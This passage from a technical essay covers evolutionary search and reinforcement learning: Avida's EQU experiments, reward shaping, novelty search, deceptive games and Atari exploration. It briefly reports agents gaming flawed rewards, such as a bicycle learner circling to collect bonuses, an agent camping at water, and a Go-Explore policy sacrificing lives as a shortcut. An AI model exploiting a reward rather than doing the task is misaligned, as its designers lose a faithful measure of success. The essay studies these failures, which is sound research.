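| Function | NOT | NAND | AND | OR-NOT | OR | AND-NOT | NOR | XOR | EQU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed multiplied by | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

EQU returns a 1 in every position where its two inputs agree. It is two-bit parity with the answers reversed, so knowing only one input doesn't help predict the answer. The only logic instruction in Avida is NAND, which returns 0 if both bits are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move the results, and the shortest program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. An organism received no reward for an output with 31 of its 32 bits correct.

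The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| all nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested more programs than those in the first, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and copied faster. Rewarding the intermediate steps made a very large difference, but the result doesn't show that EQU is unreachable without those rewards, since zero successes out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

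No particular one of the eight simpler functions was essential. At least one population in ten evolved EQU under each of the 36 ways to withhold the reward from one or two of them. The drop from 46% to 34% in the share of populations that evolved EQU could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could evolve from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply is fair for biology, but it doesn't establish how often an engineer's task has useful intermediate stages.

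### Steps that made the programs worse

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population back to its ancestor, step by step. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the steps up to that point, 45 had raised fitness, 48 had made no difference and 18 had lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have spread along with a useful mutation. But step 110 destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the program that had EQU, EQU disappeared.

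The first mutation destroyed NAND, which halved the program's speed. The next produced EQU, which multiplied the speed by 32, but also destroyed AND, which divided it by 4. Together the two mutations made the program about four times faster. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

Three cases could be luck, but Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, blocked harmful mutations to test whether populations did worse without them. Before a new program entered the population, the software measured its fitness in a trial run. If the program was less fit than its parent, the software undid the mutation or tried another. After about 45,000 generations, populations without harmful mutations had significantly lower fitness than the controls, whichever method he used. At least one population in each condition still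 matched the best controls, so routes without any loss of fitness existed but were hard to find.

Covert then looked for the mutations responsible. The lines of descent in his 50 control populations contained 626 mutations that had reduced fitness by more than 1%. Of these, 36 survived to the end and had become beneficial in combination with later mutations. For each of the 36, he restarted evolution 20 times from the program with the harmful mutation and 20 times from its parent, and allowed no further harmful mutations. The populations that started with the harmful mutation ended significantly fitter in 11 of the 36 comparisons, and those that started with the parent did so in none.

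In the case he studied most closely, the mutation lowered fitness by 9% because it undid an earlier change that had made copying faster. A later mutation then produced EQU and raised fitness eightfold, although on its own it would have cut fitness by 99%. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. When further harmful mutations were blocked, all 20 populations that started with the first mutation evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started from the parent did. When harmful mutations were allowed, 13 of 20 populations that started from the parent evolved EQU, all through a harmful step. The small gain in copying speed had left the parent unable to reach EQU without first losing fitness.

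A large population can tolerate such losses because a slightly worse program survives for a few generations among thousands of others, and its descendants may acquire the second mutation in that time. However, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) found in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* that the long-term benefit shrank or vanished when they raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially.

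Changing the rewards over time can also keep a population from settling. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, found that cyclic changes led Avida populations to genomes from which single mutations could produce more kinds of behavior. But harsh changes harmed the populations in the long run, and those from milder cycles adapted better to entirely new environments.

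### A robot arm that stops before the hole

A reinforcement learner usually has a single policy instead of a population, and its variation comes from random actions. Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (*Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*, 2026) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to pick up a peg and push it into a tight hole. The arm earned separate rewards for approaching the peg, closing the gripper, lifting, and aligning the peg with the hole. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

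With these staged rewards, the arm learned the early stages and then stalled, most often just before insertion. The stall develops as follows:

1. Every attempt ends with the same partial solution and earns about the same return.
2. PPO judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better the attempt went than expected. A second network, the critic, learns what return to expect from each state. When all attempts earn the same, the critic predicts that return well and the advantages shrink to noise around zero. The data no longer mark any action as better than another.
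3. The policy draws each joint command from a bell curve around a preferred value. As training polishes the movements that already work, the curve narrows.
4. A narrower curve makes an accidental insertion less likely. Without insertions there are no new rewards, so the advantages stay at zero and nothing stops the curve from narrowing further.

The last two steps can shut off exploration quickly. Suppose the peg goes in only if one command exceeds its preferred value by 0.75. This happens in 6.7% of attempts with a standard deviation of 0.5, in 0.13% at 0.25, and in about one in a billion at 0.125. In a real insertion, several joints must move together over several moments, so the true odds fall faster. The learner can't detect a slope towards insertion from a batch of attempts that contains no insertion, even though the slope still exists because a bell curve never reaches zero.

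The critic can also lower its estimates for too many states. If one clumsy movement knocks the peg over, the estimates fall for the states around that moment, even though most of the actions that led there were right. In some runs, the penalty for knocking the peg over discouraged the arm from approaching it at all.

An entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards random choices, would widen the curve again, but it would add randomness at every stage, including those the arm has already mastered. If the arm completes each of four mastered stages 99% of the time, it reaches the hole in 96% of attempts. If the extra noise lowers that to 80% per stage, it reaches the hole in only 41%, and each further stage makes the tradeoff worse. The same tradeoff applies to the (1+1) EA on Jump, where flipping more bits speeds up the crossing but slows down the climb.

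Minelli and colleagues changed what the critic estimates. Their critic gives a value Q(s,a) for each action in a state instead of one value for the whole state. At every step, it compares the action the arm took with 32 alternatives sampled from the policy in the same state:

relative advantage = Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a₁), …, Q(s,a₃₂).

This comparison can still rank actions when all attempts earn the same return, because the critic has learned from many slightly different actions. The researchers add it to the usual advantage. At first the two often had opposite signs and cancelled, so the final version compares the action with the best or the worst alternative, depending on the sign of the usual advantage. They also keep the standard deviation at or above 0.25, because 32 nearly identical actions would leave nothing to compare.

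Over five runs, ordinary PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift, but never earned the insertion reward. The modified version stalled at the same point, got past it after about 650 training iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return. Keeping the policy random was necessary but not enough, since PPO with the same minimum on randomness but the old critic either stayed stuck or got past this point much later.

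The evidence comes from one simulated task. Even with the new critic, the arm's first insertion of the peg still depends on chance, because until then the critic can rank actions only by the rewards of the earlier stages.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Staged rewards can also lure a learner away from the task altogether. An early program that was learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is meant to be higher for more promising states. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

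F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonuses cancel over an episode. For three steps, with the usual discounting, they add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ₀, whatever the agent does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this without knowledge of the environment.

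The grid world with the pit that pays +5 shows what does change. Let d be the number of steps from a cell to the goal, and compare two potentials that differ only by a constant, both set to zero in the pits and at the goal:

| | No bonus | Φ = −d | Φ = 8 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stepping from (2,1) into the pit | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Reward for stepping from (2,1) past the pit | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
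| Reward for the last step to the goal | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Value of the route to the pit | 4.00 | 12.00 | 4.00 |
| Value of the route to the goal | 6.38 | 14.38 | 6.38 |

The goal remains better by 2.38 in every column. But with Φ = −d, the single step into the pit becomes twice as attractive, because ending the episode cancels a negative potential. With Φ = 8 − d, that step becomes less attractive, but the reward at the goal is also weaker. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how shifting the potential in this way can speed up learning without changing which states it favors.

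This also explains why potential-based shaping doesn't always make a good policy easier to find. If every policy's average reward shifts by the same amount, the reward landscape keeps all its local optima and plateaus. The bonus therefore doesn't help a search that compares only whole-episode totals, or a learner that follows the exact policy gradient. It helps learners that have to estimate values from limited experience, because it gives them earlier feedback on single steps. The ideal Φ(s) is the value of each state under the best policy, which is known only once the task has been solved. With that potential, the best action earns zero on average and every other action earns less, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly.

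Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a line of lava, seeing only the cells near it. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made PPO learn faster. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit and led to more than twice as many deaths early in training. They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. Stepping back and forth between two cells earned about 2.0, while reaching the goal earned at most 1, and none of the 20 agents learned the task.

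Even the better potential sometimes failed. On a grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with a narrower view got stuck in loops and never learned, and shifting the potential didn't help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally but were easier to tune because their exact size mattered less.

### How experts choose rewards

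Most designers adjust the reward until the agent seems to learn, rather than using a potential. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, do this for an hour each. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

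Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and that having water mattered more than having food, and so gave a reward of 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

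The rewards favor staying at the water, where the agent collects 0.3 on most steps at no risk. Food can be nine steps away, and on 61% of trips that long the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives. It then can't eat, and loses 1 per step on the way back. Another participant described this error aloud but submitted a reward with the same fault.

Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the real task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones, so a designer who tested only an easy layout would have missed the problem. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score, yet 97% of participants added extra rewards. The study covers a single toy task and gave participants just an hour, but real tasks are rarely this simple.

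### What intermediate rewards need

An agent must not be able to get more reward from an intermediate step than from finishing the task. A program in Avida could earn each speed factor only once, so it gained nothing by repeating NAND, whereas the agent at the water was rewarded for every time step it stayed there. A potential-based reward would have removed the incentive to stay, because it rewards the agent for quenching its thirst and penalizes it for becoming thirsty again.

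The reward for a later stage also has to outweigh the damage that stage does to earlier ones. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, usually because they broke a simpler function. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation broke AND, which had multiplied the program's speed by 4. If EQU had multiplied speed by only 2, the same mutation would have halved the program's speed.

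The stages should build something that the final solution uses. In that population, 22 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed already served simpler functions. Goldberg's deceptive blocks lead the search away from the solution, because their partial rewards favor zeros and the solution consists of ones.

Finally, the learner's own variation has to be able to reach the next stage. Avida offered many routes to EQU, and each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the programs from which EQU arose. The robot arm had to move the peg through one fixed sequence, and the staged rewards left a gap between alignment and insertion that ordinary PPO didn't cross. Easier versions of the task, such as one with a wider hole, might have narrowed that gap.

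Whether a reward meets these conditions depends partly on the learner. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards for the food-and-water task and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. One reward produced about seven times as many well-fed steps at 0.8 as at 0.99. The researchers recommend using one definition of the reward to state the task and measure success, and another to train the agent, tuned like any other training setting.

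## Mazes and video games in which apparent progress leads away from the goal

In a maze with dead ends, selecting for closeness to the goal can work no better than selecting at random, even though getting closer is the obvious intermediate step to reward in a navigation task.

### A maze in which closeness misleads

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four sensors that indicate the goal's direction. The network's two outputs turn the robot and drive it forwards or backwards. The evolutionary method, NEAT, starts with a population of 250 small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections through mutation.

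Every robot gets the same amount of time. In the ordinary version of the experiment, a robot's fitness is f = b − d, where d is its distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps fitness positive. A robot solves the maze if it stops within five units of the goal.

The harder of the two mazes has dead ends that lead towards the goal. A robot that drives into one ends up close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. These dead ends are local optima because the open route first leads away from the goal. Networks that only start to follow that route score worse than networks that stay in a dead end, so selection removes them.

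Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley had introduced three years earlier, drops the goal from the score. It describes each robot's behavior by its final position, x, and rewards the robot for ending far from where others have ended:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions, k is 15, and dist is the squared distance. The neighbors come from the current population and a permanent archive of every behavior whose novelty exceeded a threshold when it first appeared. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

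Suppose a robot stops in a crowded dead end, where the 15 nearest final positions are all 2 units away. Its novelty is 4, the square of that distance. A robot that stops in a corridor 20 units from its 15 nearest positions has a novelty of 400, even if it is much farther from the goal. Once many robots have stopped in that corridor, novelty there falls too. The same happens in any dead end, so the population keeps moving to new places.

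| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Average tries | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |
| novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |

On the hard maze, the successful novelty runs took 35,109 tries on average. The difference between three and four successes was not statistically significant, so closeness to the goal gave the search no usable guidance there. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, but a variety of networks wasn't enough because many different networks can drive into the same dead end.

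Novelty search also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk, though the gain was smaller. The robot covered 4.04 metres on average under novelty search and 2.88 metres when evolution rewarded distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

### What the designer still decides

Novelty search ignores the goal, but the designer has to say what counts as a behavior. Final position is a well-chosen description, because the task is to reach a position. Lehman and Stanley tried several others on the hard maze:

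| Behavior described by | Result |
|---|---|
| exact final position | 39 of 40 runs solved the maze, in 35,109 tries on average |
| position at 200 moments during the trial | no significant slowdown |
| final square on a 4 × 4 grid | 117,107 tries on average |
| distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs solved the maze |

The extra detail in the second row did little harm, and even a very coarse grid worked, because it still distinguished distant parts of the maze. The version that measures only distance from the goal treats two robots at opposite ends of the maze as the same if their distances are equal, so a robot that discovers a new corridor may get no credit for it. This version resembles the bit-string search that prefers rare reward values. It still did better than selecting for closeness to the goal.

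Walls matter as much as the description. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. In a closed maze, a robot has to get better at steering around walls to end somewhere new, but in the open one it only has to change its heading slightly.

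Another way to escape a dead end is to reward behavior that breaks a trend. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) use at least two past generations to predict where the population will go next, and reward robots for deviating from the prediction. Unlike novelty search, surprise search may return to places it already visited. It was as efficient as novelty search on four hand-made mazes, and on 60 generated mazes it succeeded more often and faster on average. But the designer has to choose a prediction model as well as a description of behavior. Deceptive mazes remain a standard test for such methods. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) again describes behavior by final position and leaves out the objective.

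Quality-diversity search uses the objective again, but only to compare similar behaviors. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the designer divides the possible behaviors into cells, such as the squares of a grid laid over the maze. Each cell stores the best solution found so far with that behavior. The algorithm repeatedly picks stored solutions, mutates them, and puts each result into its cell if the cell is empty or holds something worse. A robot in a far corner therefore doesn't compete with one in a dead end near the goal, and remains available for further mutation. The output is a collection of solutions, such as the most energy-efficient way found to reach each part of the maze.

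Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, solved deceptive problems without measuring novelty or diversity. They rewarded a robot at each time step for moving towards the goal, but added up the rewards separately for each region of the maze. They chose parents by lexicase selection. To choose each parent, the algorithm puts the regions in a random order, keeps only the robots with the best score in the first region, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one is left.

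An invented example with four regions shows why this helps:

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, into the dead end | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Robot B, onto the open route | −20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Selection by total score always picks A. Lexicase selection picks B whenever the upper right comes before the upper left in the shuffle, which is half the time.

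In the deceptive maze, the version with a single total failed, while the versions with separate regions reached the goal faster than MAP-Elites. Boldi and colleagues also tried the knight's tour, in which a knight must visit every square of a chessboard exactly once. A tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

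In these cases, the trouble came from compressing the objective into one number and always favoring the highest score, so Lehman and Stanley's result doesn't mean that a search must give up its objective. Dividing the maze into regions uses knowledge about positions, much as novelty search does, but dividing each trial into periods of time worked about as well in the deceptive maze and requires hardly any knowledge of the task.

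### Does a robot learn the maze or how to explore?

Lehman and Stanley evolved and tested their robots in the same maze, from the same starting point. The task is therefore underspecified, because a network that encodes one sequence of turns scores as well as one that could find its way through any maze. Novelty search doesn't remove this problem, because each robot only has to reach one unusual place, even though the population as a whole has to spread through the maze.

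Novelty search succeeded 39 times and random selection 4 times, which counts against critics' claim that novelty search is really a random or exhaustive search. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune conclude that the robots acquire skills that carry over to mazes they did not evolve in. This is plausible for a robot with rangefinders, because steering away from walls is useful in any maze. But a robot can have this exploration skill without any internal map it could use to decide which way to go.

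### Games designed to deceive

Novelty search and quality diversity were first used with small evolved networks. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues combined them with evolution strategies, a population-based method that can train deep networks, for tasks with sparse or deceptive rewards. Most deep reinforcement learning methods, however, train a single policy, and researchers have built games to find out what misleads them.

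Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, define a deceptive game as one whose rewards or other features, by design, lead an agent away from the best policy. The games hide nothing. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy, but a real agent has to take shortcuts, and each kind of trap exploits one of them:

- A greed trap offers a small reward now that puts a larger one out of reach.
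- A smoothness trap hides the best solution among very bad ones. It catches methods that search mainly where earlier results were good.
- A generality trap sets up a rule that is right almost every time and then breaks it. It catches agents that generalize from experience.

A more sophisticated agent can therefore be easier to deceive than one that only checks the result of its next move, because the simpler agent does not fall into the generality trap.

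In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method, on four such games. They trained five agents per game for five million frames each. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which were not trained but could search ahead for 40 milliseconds per move using an exact simulator of the game.

In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a path with a few coins nearby and a path with more coins farther away, and can't turn back. A2C learned to take the path with more coins in the two small levels, but settled on the nearby coins in the largest level.

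In Flower, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. The A2C agent found a circuit through all the flowers, and its score rose. Then it became so fast that the flowers no longer had time to grow, and its score fell. Getting stuck in a local optimum doesn't explain this drop, because a hill climber that compared whole-episode scores would have rejected the faster circuit. A2C learned from stretches of five steps and relied on its critic's estimates of later rewards, so picking a seedling now could look like an improvement even when it lowered the total.

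In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point, but the tenth kills the agent and deducts 20 points. A bar on the character shows how full the agent is, while a waiter keeps putting down more mints. The agent rushed to the first mints, ate them, and tried to avoid the rest until they trapped it. It never learned to wait until the end of the game before eating. Training had not settled after five million frames, so a longer run might have done better.

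Invest requires the agent to accept a loss before a gain. It can lend points to three bankers, who pay back more later:

| Banker | Points lent | Points returned | Delay in steps | Value of the return when lending, at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 3.7 |
| red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8.2 |
| blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 4.0 |

At first the untrained agent bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. As it learned to avoid immediate losses, it dropped the blue banker, then the red, then the green, and its score fell. Later it rediscovered only the green banker. The last column of the table shows that the agent could be short-sighted in two ways. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, lending to the blue banker is not worthwhile, so an agent that avoids it may be pursuing its objective correctly. Lending to the red banker is still worthwhile, so an agent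 that avoids it has failed to connect the loan with a payment 60 steps later.

The trained agents also developed an odd habit of running to a far corner after lending to the green banker, waiting there for the money, and running back to lend again. Standing next to the banker would have been quicker. The trip took about as long as the loan, so the agents had apparently learned to associate the corner with the payment. Agents from different training runs settled on different corners. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

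| Game | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Flower | 229 | 605 | 7 |
| Invest | 70 | 190 | 1 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |

At least one planner beat A2C on each of these four games. One planner beat it on three, but none beat it on all four. A2C came last on the mints, where a planner can use its simulator to find that the next mint is fatal. It came second in Invest, where five of the six planners scored below 18, probably because they couldn't search far enough ahead in 40 milliseconds to reach the payments. The planner that did best in Flower scored only 1.3 in the largest level of DeceptiCoins. High scores in Flower don't prove foresight. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planners did well there because, like the untrained agent, they were slow at collecting flowers.

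### Seventy correct decisions before the first reward

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, became the best-known test of exploration because its first reward is so hard to reach. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player has to do: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key. These steps cover only the first of 24 rooms. DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

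Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. Even if half the available actions were acceptable at each decision, a random player would succeed about once in 2⁷⁰ (roughly 10²¹) attempts. Every policy that fails to reach the key earns zero, so the obstacle is a plateau, much like the one in Needle.

Pitfall!, another Atari game, also has deceptive rewards. The player loses points by touching hazards, and treasures are far apart. A random player averages −229 points, while a player that touches nothing scores 0. Learning to avoid hazards therefore improves the score but discourages the agent from travelling to the treasures.

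The usual remedy is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Count bonuses shrink with each visit to a state. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), the bonus for an observation that has occurred N times before is 1/√(N + 1), which is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. Game screens rarely repeat exactly, so practical versions estimate a "pseudo-count" from how much a predictor's probability for a screen rises after training on it once more. Curiosity bonuses use prediction error instead. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

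These bonuses give the agent a signal where the reward is flat, but that signal can mislead too. Anderson and colleagues point out that a game could punish exploration. In the example with the counts, the agent can inspect an alarm and learn something, or keep a display running that shows more varied labels. Over any period of at least 64 steps, the policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection.

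Random noise can also keep prediction error high forever, a problem known as the noisy TV. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests a bonus based on learning progress, which is robust to noise. An agent with this bonus made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while one using RND needed 50 million.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Exploring by random actions also makes it hard to return to a promising place. If an agent needs 70 correct decisions to reach the edge of what it has explored, and deviates at 5% of them, it gets there without deviating in only about 3% of attempts (0.95⁷⁰). The robot arm had the same problem with its earlier stages.

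Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman (2019), in *Go-Explore*, avoided this by saving the game. Their algorithm groups similar game states into cells and keeps an archive with a saved state for each cell, rather like MAP-Elites. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has rarely visited.
2. Load the saved state.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
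4. Save any new cells, and replace an old entry if the new route to its cell is better.

This phase produces good runs but no policy. A second phase trains a policy by starting it near the end of a good run and moving the starting point backwards as it improves. With this curriculum, the policy never has to cross the whole plateau at once.

Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous record for such programs. With substantial extra knowledge of the game, it averaged over 650,000 and became the first algorithm to score above zero on Pitfall!. *TopoExplore* (2026), which reuses these cells (groups of similar states), reads the level, room, keys and position directly from the game's memory. Without such help, Go-Explore has to group states by how the screen looks.

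A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), passed the human record of 1.2 million. A variant that returns to cells with a trained policy instead of a saved game learned to sacrifice lives, because dying did not lower the score and was sometimes the quickest way back to a room's entrance. It then often arrived at the end of a level with no lives left, where a bug blocks further progress. To prevent this, the researchers ended each episode at the first death.

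### Where exploration stands in 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) also search from saved states in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, but without an archive of cells. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of a game at once, mostly repeating one random action for 3 to 20 steps. Copies that lose a life restart from the copy with the most points. If several are tied, they restart from the one with the least familiar screen, as measured by RND. If every copy in a group dies, they go back to earlier saved states.

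Exploration failed when the researchers removed the measure of familiarity. Curiosity methods use the same signal, but here the algorithm uses it to choose where to search next, so no policy has to learn to maximize it. A policy trained to maximize a curiosity bonus has to keep adapting, because the bonus disappears from each place the policy reaches.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single continuous stream of play, without using saved states. Wayfarer looks for features of the screen that change slowly and that its actions can influence, such as the character's position in a large area. For each feature, it learns one skill that increases it and one that decreases it. The agent can then choose a skill instead of a single button press, so reaching the first key takes a few decisions instead of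 70.

| Method | Loads saved states | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | no | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME, a stronger method with exploration bonuses | no | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| Wayfarer | no | 5,108 | −2.5 |
| Go-Explore without game knowledge | yes | 43,791 | 6,945 |
| GowU | yes | 196,312 | 101,972 |
| Human reference | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

The rows come from different experiments with very different amounts of training, so small differences in score mean little. Wayfarer is most comparable to the other agents limited to 200 million frames. Of these, Rainbow and IQN, two successors of DQN, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game, scored 2,524.

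The big gap is between methods that can load saved states and methods that can't. Loading is easy in a simulator but usually impractical for a physical robot. GowU's designers also helped it by treating any loss of points in Pitfall! as a failure and switching off the game's timer during exploration. These changes removed the need to weigh penalties or lost time against distant treasures during the search.

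Wayfarer's skills carry over to new places, at least in selected examples. After 0.4% of its training, when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it had one skill for moving right and down ladders and another for moving left along ropes. Both worked in rooms it had never visited and avoided the deadly skulls there. In Pitfall!, it learned to cross a deadly puddle and climb out of holes within the first fifth of training, but it never achieved a positive score.

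## A two-state problem in which policy gradients see only one change at a time

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents fail because they almost never reach a reward. A policy gradient method can also stop improving too early, even when it visits every state and knows the exact effect of every action. Bhandari and Russo (2019) devised a two-state problem where this happens in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, and DeWeese and Qu used it to explain what the gradient leaves out.

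### The policy gradient theorem

Let θ be the parameters of a policy and J(θ) its average return from the starting states. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [Q(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)].

The average is over the states s that the policy visits and the actions a that it takes there.

- Each state counts in proportion to the time the policy spends in it, with later visits discounted. A state that the policy never visits has no effect on the gradient.
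- π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the parameter change that raises it fastest in relative terms. The logarithm compensates for rare actions coming up less often in the average.
- Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and following the current policy from then on.
- The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns shares of time into a discounted number of visits. With γ = 0.8, the visits add up to 5.

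The formula needs no derivative of the environment, so a program can estimate the gradient from episodes alone. But because the formula relies on Q(s,a), the gradient accounts for changing only one action at a time.

### Two states and one parameter

The agent is in either the left or the right state, and at each step it goes left or right. Switching states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6. A single parameter θ sets the probability of going right in both states, as if the agent couldn't see where it was. The learner tries to minimize cost, so it moves against the gradient.

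Always going left costs 5 from the left state and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 from the right state, or 5.4 on average. Always going right costs 2 from the left state and 0 from the right state, or 1.2 on average. The best policy is therefore θ = 1.

With one parameter and two actions, the slope is the extra cost of going right once instead of left, multiplied by the discounted visits and added up over the states. For a learner that always goes left, it comes to +7.8:

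| State | Discounted visits | Cost of going right once, then always left | Cost of always going left | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 4.6 | 6.8 | 5 | +8.28 |
| right | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6 | −0.48 |

Raising θ slightly would increase the cost, so the learner stays at θ = 0. The average cost for any θ works out to

5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

It rises to about 6.7 at θ = 0.325 and then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. A learner that starts below 0.325 ends up always going left, and one that starts above it finds the best policy. A learner that starts by choosing with a fair coin flip would therefore succeed. The learner gets stuck only if something, such as earlier training on another task, has already given it a strong preference for the left.

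An entropy bonus can remove this local optimum, but it has to be large. If the agent receives 0.5 times the entropy of its choice at every step, the local optimum disappears and θ settles at about 0.998. At 0.4 times the entropy, θ still settles at about 0.03 if it starts near zero.

### Why the gradient misses repeated moves

Going right pays off only if the agent then stays there. From the left state, going right for k steps and then always left costs 2 + 6 × 0.8ᵏ:

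| Steps to the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from the left state | 5 | 6.80 | 5.84 | 5.07 | 4.46 |

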